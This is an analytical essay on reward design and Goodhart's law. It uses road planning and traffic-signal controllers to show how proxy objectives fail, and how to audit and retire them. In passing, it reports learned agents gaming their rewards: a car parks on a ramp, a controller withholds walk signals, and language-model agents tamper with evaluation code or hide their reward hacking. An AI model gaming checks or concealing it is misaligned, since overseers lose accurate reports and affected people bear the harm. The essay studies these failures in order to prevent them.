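We can learn about reward design from a bad road only if the agency's objective led to it. Agencies also make bad decisions because their forecasts are wrong, which a better objective would not fix. The test is whether planners with the same objective and a perfect forecast, including of how travellers will respond, would still make the bad decision. If they would, the objective is at fault, and otherwise the forecast is.

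The freeway example from earlier shows how the test works. A forecast that assumes a fixed number of trips predicts that a fifth lane will save about 667 hours a morning, but travellers gain only about 354. Suppose the lane costs as much as 500 hours of their time is worth. Planners who used this forecast would build the lane, but they would reject it if they had a perfect forecast, even though their goal of saving time at a reasonable price would be the same.

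### One road, two forecasts

Nobody has a perfect forecast, but Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, came close to this test by using a better one. They had consultants appraise Nordhavnsvej, a planned road in a congested part of Copenhagen, with two forecasts. One allowed drivers to change only their routes, while the other also allowed them to change how often they travelled, where they went and whether they drove.

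| | Only routes change | Trips, destinations and modes also change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day on the new road | 21,740 | 22,820 |
| Value of time saved, million kroner | 4,589 | 2,749 |
| Net value of the road, million kroner | 2,157 | 403 |
| Change in carbon dioxide in the first year, tons | −897 | +1,525 |

Five percent more traffic cut the time savings by 40%, because the surrounding roads were already close to capacity. It also cut the road's net value by more than four-fifths. The road still passed, so the comparison does not prove that building it was a mistake. But even the better forecast left out slower changes, such as people moving house. Næss and colleagues think the project might have failed with less cautious estimates.

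The difference was due to congestion. On a planned motorway in a less crowded part of the region, the better forecast predicted 10 to 11% more traffic but reduced the estimated time savings by only 2.7%.

Widening that doesn't reduce delay for long fails even when judged by delay alone, so it is largely a forecasting error. That conclusion depends on the form of the objective, though. Næss and colleagues also report a simulation of the main roads around Oslo, which estimated how many lanes would keep traffic flowing freely in 2030. Counting induced traffic raised the estimate by as many as six lanes on some roads. Planners who weigh time savings against cost will build less if they foresee the extra traffic, but planners who have to meet a fixed standard will build more, so for them a perfect forecast makes the outcome worse, and the fault lies in the standard.

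Forecasting errors are not always honest mistakes either. In a survey of 453 people involved in Scandinavian transport decisions, politicians on average leaned towards agreeing that bigger roads increase traffic, and consultants and researchers agreed more strongly. A member of the Danish parliament's transport committee told interviewers that politicians had counted induced traffic on a planned toll link when the project's finances needed it, but were less keen to count it in the environmental assessment. *Transport modelling in the context of the 'predict and provide' paradigm* (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) also looks beyond ignorance and technical difficulty to explain why planners still leave induced traffic out. If officials choose a forecast to suit an aim they haven't declared, the test will classify the failure as a forecasting error even though the aim is at fault.

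Outcomes in Norway fit either explanation. *Do Planners Get it Right?* (2011) found that traffic forecasts for toll roads were fairly accurate, while forecasts for roads without tolls were generally too low, possibly because planners ignored induced traffic.

### Sorting the other cases

Perfect forecasts would let a few more flats through, but they would not remove the penalty on infill. In the earlier example, 100 flats in a town centre added 20 cars to a junction that carried 780, and the grade fell from D to E. If the trip rates were 55% too high, as Millard-Ball's national figures suggest, the flats would really add about 13 cars and the junction would just keep its D. But another two cars would lower the grade to E, and the homes at the urban edge would still pass with two and a half times as much driving. Because better forecasts would not have fixed this bias, California adopted a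 new objective.

The car that parked on the ramp is the clearest example of a reward error. The researchers trained and tested the agent in the same simulation, so it had every chance to learn the effects of its actions, but it still blocked the ramp.

Some failures fit neither category. San Francisco's bicycle plan stalled because the city had skipped an environmental review, and no forecast or measure would have changed that. The long waits under Manchester's waiting-time reward are also hard to classify. The test counts them as forecasting errors because an agent that could foresee the result of every choice would have avoided them, but the likely cause is poor learning.

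| Case | Does the bad decision survive a perfect forecast? | Kind of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening to save time at a reasonable cost | Often not | Mostly forecasting | Studies of induced travel; two forecasts for one road |
| Widening to meet a fixed standard | Yes, and it may get worse | Objective | One simulation of Oslo |
| Rejecting infill to protect a grade | Usually | Objective, plus inflated trip counts | Arithmetic; Florida's own findings, without a count of homes moved |
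| Giving 20 cars priority over a full bus | Yes | Objective | Arithmetic |
| Inflated credits for reduced driving | No | Forecasting what would have happened otherwise | Arithmetic; no results yet |
| Halting San Francisco's bicycle plan | Yes | Legal procedure | Court rulings |
| Parking a car on the ramp | Yes | Objective | Repeated simulations |
| Longer waits from a waiting-time reward | No | Learning | Simulations of one junction |

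### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. Traffic has examples of all four, though some fit better than others.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise, because picking the options with the highest scores also picks those whose scores are too high by luck. Suppose the true benefits of road projects average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, honest forecasting errors have the same spread, and both follow a bell curve. Projects with a forecast benefit of 120 will then deliver 110 on average.

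Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) use this effect in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* to dispute the claim that disappointing projects prove deception. They took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, and added random errors to simulate forecasts. A simulated planner then chose the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. The forecasts as a whole had no bias, but the chosen projects still disappointed on average. They were nevertheless far better than a random selection. This effect fits Goodhart's law only loosely, because it comes from errors in forecasting an outcome. Perfect forecasts would eliminate it even if the planner was pursuing the wrong outcome.

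Noise can do more damage when it occasionally produces very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still suggests a better result. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result.

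*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization reaches situations where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Average speed tracks commute time when people drive normally, but not when a car parks on a ramp. This case is also partly causal, because the ramp agent created a new situation, while Manheim and Garrabrant's basic version involves selecting among existing ones.

In *causal* Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, the action itself changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. They give the example of someone who builds so many windmills in a windy place that the windmills alter the wind. The widened junction whose grade improves while its queue moves to the next signal is a better traffic example than induced travel. In induced travel, roads with more space per car are faster until an agency adds space and more cars arrive. This breaks the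 link between lanes and delay, but delay still measures how long drivers wait.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own aims, such as the solo drivers in Los Angeles who set their transponders to get a carpool's free trip. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect, after a story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. The example fits well because the drivers change the measurement without sharing a car.

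### When more optimization starts to hurt

These variants explain why a proxy might fail, but not when an optimizer should stop. Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to answer that question for reinforcement learning. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Together, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's shows how much they disagree.

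An agent that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The path can turn again at each new face, and the proxy rises more slowly for the same amount of change in behaviour, so harm becomes more likely late in the process.

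In a simplified example, a traffic signal balances only two scores, one for drivers and one for pedestrians. The proxy counts only the drivers' score, while the true reward is the sum of both scores. The distance between two policies is the straight-line distance between their pairs of scores. If drivers gain 4 and pedestrians lose 3 when the signal switches from policy A to policy B, the distance between the policies is 5.

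| Policy | Drivers | Pedestrians | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 14 | −3 | 0.8 | 11 |
| C | 17 | −7 | 0.6 | 10 |

The agent prefers C, but B is better. A designer who does not know the true reward can still detect the danger if the angle is known to be at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a move from one policy to another lowers at least one possible true reward within that angle exactly when

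(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance between the policies) < sin θ × (length of the proxy)

The length excludes any part of the reward that no policy can affect, and here it is 1. With equal weights, the true reward is at 45 degrees to the proxy, and sin 45° is about 0.71. The move from A to B gains 0.8 per unit, which is more than 0.71, so it is safe for every true reward within 45 degrees of the proxy. The move from B to C gains 0.6, which is less, so the designer should stop at B.

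If pedestrians really count half as much as drivers, the true reward is 12.5 at B and 13.5 at C, so the cautious designer has stopped too soon. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented a decline every time but lost between 10 and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The proof that B is the best place to stop in the worst case assumes that the proxy gain per unit keeps shrinking. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a poor place, but it still prevents a decline. In a large system, estimating how often a policy takes every action in every state takes a lot of resources.

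A road agency could hardly use the rule as written. Nobody has expressed the public's idea of good transport in a mathematical form whose angle to delay could be measured. The theory also assumes a fixed set of possible policies, but a city's options change as it builds.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers what happens when an optimizer never stops. If resources are limited and the proxy leaves something out, maximizing the proxy pushes the omitted thing as low as it can go, because any resources spent on it could raise the proxy instead. The result is worse than the starting point if losing one of the omitted things entirely would outweigh every possible gain. Pedestrians' time to cross a junction might be one of these things. The argument applies only to the long run and doesn't show when the decline would happen.

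Neth points out that the obvious remedy, to stop optimizing when things get worse, requires somebody to notice, that the effects may come late, and that laws or institutions may keep the optimization going anyway. Florida, for example, took 26 years to make its concurrency rule optional for roads.

### Objections to the comparison

A road agency is not a single agent, and the people around it have their own interests. Montgomery Planning (2012), a county planning department in Maryland, reviewed other places' rules and found that developers usually hired the consultants who wrote their traffic studies, though Orlando, Boston and Baltimore used consultants hired by the public agency. Agencies also do not consistently maximize their own scores. Næss and colleagues (2012) cite research from Norway, Sweden and Denmark in which politicians did not necessarily choose the projects with the best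 appraisals.

Much of this objection is right. When a result depends on what consultants or politicians want, a group of agents with conflicting goals is a better comparison than a single agent on a simulated ramp. But the infill penalty doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An honest consultant who applied the grade correctly would still fail the flats and pass the homes at the edge.

Agencies also act slowly, and they cannot rerun history to see, for example, how Florida would have grown without concurrency. This weakens the evidence from roads, and the Copenhagen comparison only partly fixes the problem because it reran only a model. Acting slowly does give people time to object and change the rules, which training a policy overnight does not.

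Learned agents search far harder than planners do, and on the ramp only the larger networks found the harmful policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) extends this with a theoretical model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. In the same model, a less capable agent can improve on the present. If that is right, the decades of tolerable results from measuring delay are what we should expect from a weak optimizer, and they are no evidence that a strong one would be safe. The traffic record can show that a flawed measure does harm even under weak optimization, but it offers little evidence about sudden failures as agents become more capable.

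Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, provide more direct evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, which suggests that most were not simple failures of foresight. Models that almost never hacked the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer hidden where they could find it. Three models often took several games to discover the answer, then almost always used the same shortcut again, while two others never used it. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Neth, found that models also obscured their reward hacking. In both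 traffic and these experiments, a score can seem sound while honest improvements are easy and fail when they run out. Tampering with the evaluation resembles drivers' use of false transponders, but it has no good counterpart in an agency's widening of a junction. As recently as 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described manipulating a proxy as probably beyond the models it studied.

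The planning cases also have a selection problem, because people wrote about them after they went wrong. Thousands of junctions have turning lanes that cut delay and harmed nobody, but these didn't prompt legislative hearings. Eliasson and Fosgerau's point applies here in reverse, since a collection of failures will make any measure look bad, even one that usually works. These cases cannot show how often optimizing delay does harm. The infill example doesn't depend on such an estimate, because anyone can check the arithmetic for a particular junction, including one that nobody has complained about.

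## Choosing and auditing an objective

Optimizing delay does no harm at many junctions, but a city can't be sure in advance that its own junctions are among them. It needs ways to examine a measure before adopting it and to notice later if it chose badly. The failures on roads and in simulators suggest seven steps.

| Step | Case behind it | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| State the outcome for people | A bus with 50 passengers waits for 20 cars | Inference |
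| Decide who and where to count | A widened junction sends its queue to the next signal | Inference; simulations show the harm of a narrow boundary |
| Optimize the proxy hard and watch what happens | A car parks on the ramp to raise average speed | Tested in simulation |
| Let travellers respond | Extra trips cut the forecast benefits of a Copenhagen road | One comparison of forecasts |
| Keep some measures out of the target | Commute times exposed the parked car | Tested in simulation |
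| Compare forecasts with results | England revisits its major roads | In use since 2002; effect on later decisions unclear |
| Set terms for retiring the measure | Florida took 26 years to make its rule optional | Inference |

Combining the steps in this order is also an inference.

### Finding the flaws before adoption

A statement of the desired outcome should include who gets what. "Everyone who reaches this junction gets across safely and soon" is better than "low delay" because it includes both, which makes it obvious that a full bus matters more than a car. Manheim warns that when a committee's members want incompatible things, there may be no measure that tracks all their goals, and recommends structured discussion first. If shopkeepers want passing trade and parents want slower traffic, they should discuss this before an engineer chooses the weights in a reward, because that choice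 would settle the disagreement for them.

A road scheme's safety forecast can look accurate on the rebuilt road but prove far too optimistic across the wider area. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) compared forecast and actual reductions in injury collisions. On the stretches of road that 26 schemes had changed, forecasters expected about 108 fewer collisions a year, and there were about 100 fewer. Across the wider areas around 31 schemes, they expected 443 fewer, and there were 132 fewer.

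Designers then need to see what behavior the proxy rewards. On the ramp, only the larger networks found the harmful policy, so a city should train a more capable agent than it plans to use and examine the highest-scoring policies. Automatic detectors can help, but none reliably catches every kind of flaw.

Manheim suggests a less demanding exercise called "pre-gaming", in which people imagine how they could cheat a measure before anyone adopts it. It needs no simulator, so it also suits planning rules. A developer asked how to keep a junction at grade D would soon think of building fewer flats or moving to the urban edge. But the exercise reveals only the loopholes people think of, and Manheim notes that people often run it poorly. Closing every loophole with its own rule can also stop people from finding better ways to reach the goal.

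The simulator should let drivers change their routes, destinations and number of trips. If it can't, engineers can rerun it with 3, 6 and 10% more traffic to see how much the project can absorb before its benefit disappears. These reruns don't predict how much traffic will come.

### From a written description to a reward

Someone also has to turn the stated outcome into a formula. In September 2026 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a method for this that doesn't require running a simulator. One language model plays a person affected by the system and another acts as a facilitator. The two models discuss what people might want, keep the aims that can be measured with the available data, and write a short program to calculate each one. They also guess the range of values each measure could take over a whole run.

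The method then creates hypothetical runs by picking values from those ranges. A judge, either a person or a language model, chooses between two runs at a time. The runs in each pair differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare.

Suppose one imaginary run has an average speed of 20 metres a second and 5 near misses, and another has 22 and 15. If the reward is *a* × speed − *b* × near misses, a judge who prefers the first run implies that

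20a − 5b > 22a − 15b, so b > a/5

Avoiding one near miss must therefore be worth more than 0.2 metres a second of speed. Each answer rules out some weights, and the next question uses a pair for which the remaining weights give strongly conflicting rankings.

For one insulin-dosing target, the method learned a reward whose agreement with the target was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly. Both approaches used a description that a careful person might write. In traffic, the method brought no clear gain. The two approaches scored 0.95 and 0.94 for average speed, and the new method did worse on the target that also included smooth driving and safe distances, as described in the on-ramp section. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

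A language model wrote these descriptions after seeing a summary of the target, and no people judged the pairs, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a city's own description. The test could also miss exploits, because the 500 runs used to check each reward came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, and those agents had no reason to exploit the learned one. A reward could rank all 500 correctly and still give a parked car too high a score if none of the runs included one, so designers would still have to train an agent on the new reward and watch how it drives.

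### Keeping a record of the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a system's operators keep updating after deployment. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, the engineering, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. Each Reward Report distinguishes *performance metrics*, which designers put in the reward or use to tune the system, from *oversight metrics*, which people monitor separately. It also records known failures, events that should prompt a review, and every change.

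One of the paper's examples is an imaginary controller that advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. Its reward favours a target speed and penalizes following too closely. The oversight metrics include the longest time any vehicle spends on the stretch, which would reveal a car parked on a ramp even if the average speed was high. Caltrans, the state transportation department, runs the system and meets officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks.

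| Date | Entry in the change log |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The team writes the first report, based on simulation |
| January 2021 | Caltrans begins a trial on the real road |
| February | Results fall short of the simulation, so the team lengthens the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
| April | Caltrans finds that the controller holds back diesel vehicles and starts tracking them separately |
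| May | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit but make no substantial changes |
| June | Residents near Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and the agencies set up a taskforce |

In this story, officials knew about the problem ten weeks before the emergency meeting. They had an oversight metric but no threshold that required them to act, because the report left them to agree on what counted as "significant". The harm also reached Emeryville, a neighbouring city that was not included in the regular meetings. An agency copying this format should add numerical thresholds for action and invite officials from places where traffic might go. But Gilbert and colleagues invented these events, so the story doesn't show that a real report would catch such a problem.

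The paper gives no sign that an operator had adopted the format. The team produced all four examples itself, covering a chatbot, a film recommender, a game-playing system and the traffic controller. Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on the chatbot example and set up a public repository where others could contribute reports. Only the operator can commit to changing a reward, and as of January 2023, Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the chatbot, and its designers had not specified what would trigger a review.

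### What England found when it went back

England has compared road forecasts with results for much longer. Since 2002 its national road agency, now called National Highways, has evaluated its major schemes after they open. In 2019 the agency, then called Highways England, summarized 85 of these evaluations, 72 done five years after opening and 13 done after one year.

Only 59% of traffic forecasts for the period after opening were within 15% of the actual figure. Forecasters predicted too much traffic more often than too little.

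| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per trip at peak hours (21–29 schemes) | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Lifetime value of time saved (81 schemes) | £32.7 billion | £23.0 billion |
| Schemes with induced traffic | 41% of 76 | 24% of 71 |

The lifetime value result is partly a new forecast, because evaluators took the benefits observed so far and projected them over the rest of each road's life. Highways England attributes the 30% shortfall mainly to lower traffic growth than expected, often after the 2008 downturn. Trips became quicker by about as much as planned, but fewer people made them than forecast.

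These results don't suggest that new traffic had generally used up the time savings within five years. But the evaluators may have missed some induced traffic, because they counted traffic as induced only if they couldn't attribute it to background growth or to drivers switching routes. The new road may have caused some of what looked like background growth.

CPRE (2019), a countryside campaign group, gives a more negative assessment. It reports that traffic grew on average 47% more than background levels, and that none of the four schemes assessed over a longer period had reduced congestion as promised. Four schemes are too few to represent the whole program, but they show why an evaluation may need to run for more than five years.

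Highways England reported that its schemes had met 90% of their objectives. A scheme can meet the objective "improve journey times" by saving a few seconds, even if it was forecast to save minutes. Auditors should therefore compare results with the original forecasts, although these are sometimes missing, incomplete or not comparable with the evaluation data, according to National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet*.

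More recent results are worse. The agency published 16 evaluations on February 5, 2026, according to The AA's *AA analysis of smart motorway reports 2026* (2026). Eleven covered the first five years after opening, and the roads regulator, ORR, reports in its *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* that eight of those schemes were not on track to deliver the expected value for money. On part of the M6 near Birmingham, a £118 million scheme made morning rush-hour trips faster and evening ones slower, according to Highways News' *Reports say most smart motorways are not value for money*.

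An audit can influence the next project only if it arrives in time. Transport Action Network's *Smart motorway POPE findings Feb 2026* (2026), a table compiled by a campaign group, includes a one-year study of a stretch of the M1 that opened in February 2019. The agency signed it off in September 2023 and published it more than two years later.

Under National Highways' *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026), evaluators collect data before construction and again three years after opening. They also estimate what traffic and journey times would have been without the scheme, which is a clear improvement on a before-and-after comparison. The single follow-up replaces separate studies after one and five years, so results should come sooner. But induced travel typically takes three to ten years to build up, so a road could pass its only evaluation before much of the new traffic arrives.

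The agency also decides which effects to evaluate. The consultancy Oxera (2018) praised the program's systematic approach but found that its evaluations had largely covered only traffic volumes, travel times and accidents. The 2026 method covers more, including noise and air quality, but not yet wider economic effects or customers' experience.

*SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* found that most local governments in California gave "short shrift" to monitoring the driving that finished projects cause. As a result, nobody can say whether their forecasts were generally too high or too low. The state's planned check on its mitigation credits will cover only part of new development. A city could start by counting cars at the entrances of a random sample of new buildings and asking residents how far they drive, since car counts don't measure trip length.

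### When the audit measure becomes a target

If a city starts to judge a controller by the longest pedestrian wait, that number may become the next proxy. In an example from Manheim, researchers found a British phonics test useful for identifying children at risk of reading difficulties, but officials turned it into a way of grading teachers and schools. Limits can become targets too. Once regulators set maximum working hours for flight crews, some airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as they could.

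The objection is largely right about people, but an agent can't pursue a number that never enters its training. Its designers can still optimize for that number, though, by keeping the agent that scores best on it. Suppose they train ten equally good controllers, and chance errors in the audit have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The controller with the best audit score will on average look 7.7 seconds better than it is. The designers should therefore use one set of data to choose a controller and another, which nobody has seen, for the final check. After several rounds of changes, they will need new data for that check.

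Manheim's proposals for making measures harder to game have costs of their own.

Using several measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the rest. But they may all omit the same thing, as speed, queues and vehicle delay all omit pedestrians. Several measures also cost more to collect than one, and often more to satisfy, as with California's two traffic tests.

It is easy to keep an audit secret from a learning agent, because designers can leave the audit data out of its training. Secrecy works poorly for planning rules, because a developer needs to know the rule before buying land and residents need to be able to challenge it. People also work out a secret rule over time by seeing which projects pass.

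Randomization is more useful for deciding where and when to audit than for setting the weights in the rule. The city can publish the rule and choose which junctions to audit at random, so that engineers have a reason to look after all of them. Randomly changing the weights would also discourage gaming, but it would look unfair, and some of the weights would not reflect what people want.

Choosing the measure afterwards lets auditors ignore a manipulated number, but it also lets officials pick whichever number makes their project look good. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures from a list fixed in advance, and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party.

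Manheim supports these proposals with reasoning and examples from other fields, so we can only infer that they would help in traffic planning. For a public agency, the most promising combination is a short published list of measures, random audits and an outside auditor. A bad result should lead to an investigation before it affects anyone's budget or pay. Officials can still misuse such a list, but they have less to gain from improving the numbers without improving traffic.

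### Auditing one signal controller

Suppose a city wants to replace the fixed timings at a junction with a learned controller rewarded for low vehicle delay. One road into the junction is the one from the earlier worked example, where 720 vehicles an hour wait an average of 38.3 seconds. The city states the outcome it wants as "everyone gets across safely and soon, and nearby streets get no worse". It draws the boundary around the junction, its crossings, the next signal in each direction and the parallel residential streets.

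Engineers train ten controllers in a simulator that includes pedestrians and examine the one with the highest reward. It has learned to withhold the walk signal for up to five minutes when few people are waiting. This gives the approach the equivalent of two more seconds of green per cycle and cuts vehicle delay to 32.3 seconds. The engineers add a rule, separate from the reward, that no pedestrian may wait more than two minutes. The retrained controller gains only one second of green, and vehicle delay is 35.0 seconds.

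Rerunning the simulation with 3% more traffic, roughly the increase in the federal model of better signal timing, gives a delay of 38.0 seconds. With 3.3% more, the whole saving in waiting time is gone.

Before switching the controller on, the city publishes these forecasts and the results that would make it act. The limits are illustrative, and a real city would set them from its own data.

| Measurement | Forecast | When | Result that triggers a change |
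|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | 35.0 seconds | First six months | Above 38.3: restore the old timings |
| Delay per person, including bus passengers and pedestrians | Lower than before | First six months | Any clear rise: rewrite the reward to count people |
| Longest wait on foot | 2 minutes | Every day | Any longer: restore the old timings that day |
| Queues at the next signals | No longer than before | Every week | Longer for four weeks: retrain with those signals included |
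| Traffic, compared with similar junctions | Up to 3% more | After 1, 3 and 5 years | Over 3.3% more: redo the forecast and reconsider the objective |

For the first two measurements, the city can switch between the old and new timings in randomly chosen weeks. This separates the controller's effect from weather and school holidays. But drivers won't change their habits for a signal that keeps changing, so this test can't measure induced travel. To measure that, the city has to leave the new controller running at randomly chosen junctions and compare them with junctions that keep the old timings.

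One junction may also be too few to detect the change. If weekday traffic typically varies by 8% and engineers average 60 weekdays before and 60 after, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, about as large as the change they are looking for. Ten junctions would reduce it to about 0.9 points if their traffic varied independently, but neighbouring junctions tend to be busy on the same days, so the real margin would be larger. Injuries are so rare that the city would have to combine data from many junctions over several years to detect a change.

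If vehicle delay is higher than forecast, engineers should rerun the simulator with the traffic they observed. If the simulator then predicts the delay correctly, they need a better traffic forecast. If vehicle delay matches the forecast but people wait longer, the problem is the reward, because even a perfect forecast would have led to the same choice.

The city also sets the reward to expire after five years. The old timings then return unless the council votes to renew the reward after reviewing the results with an auditor who did not build the system. The engineers keep the old timings installed and test them every year, so that the council can realistically vote no.
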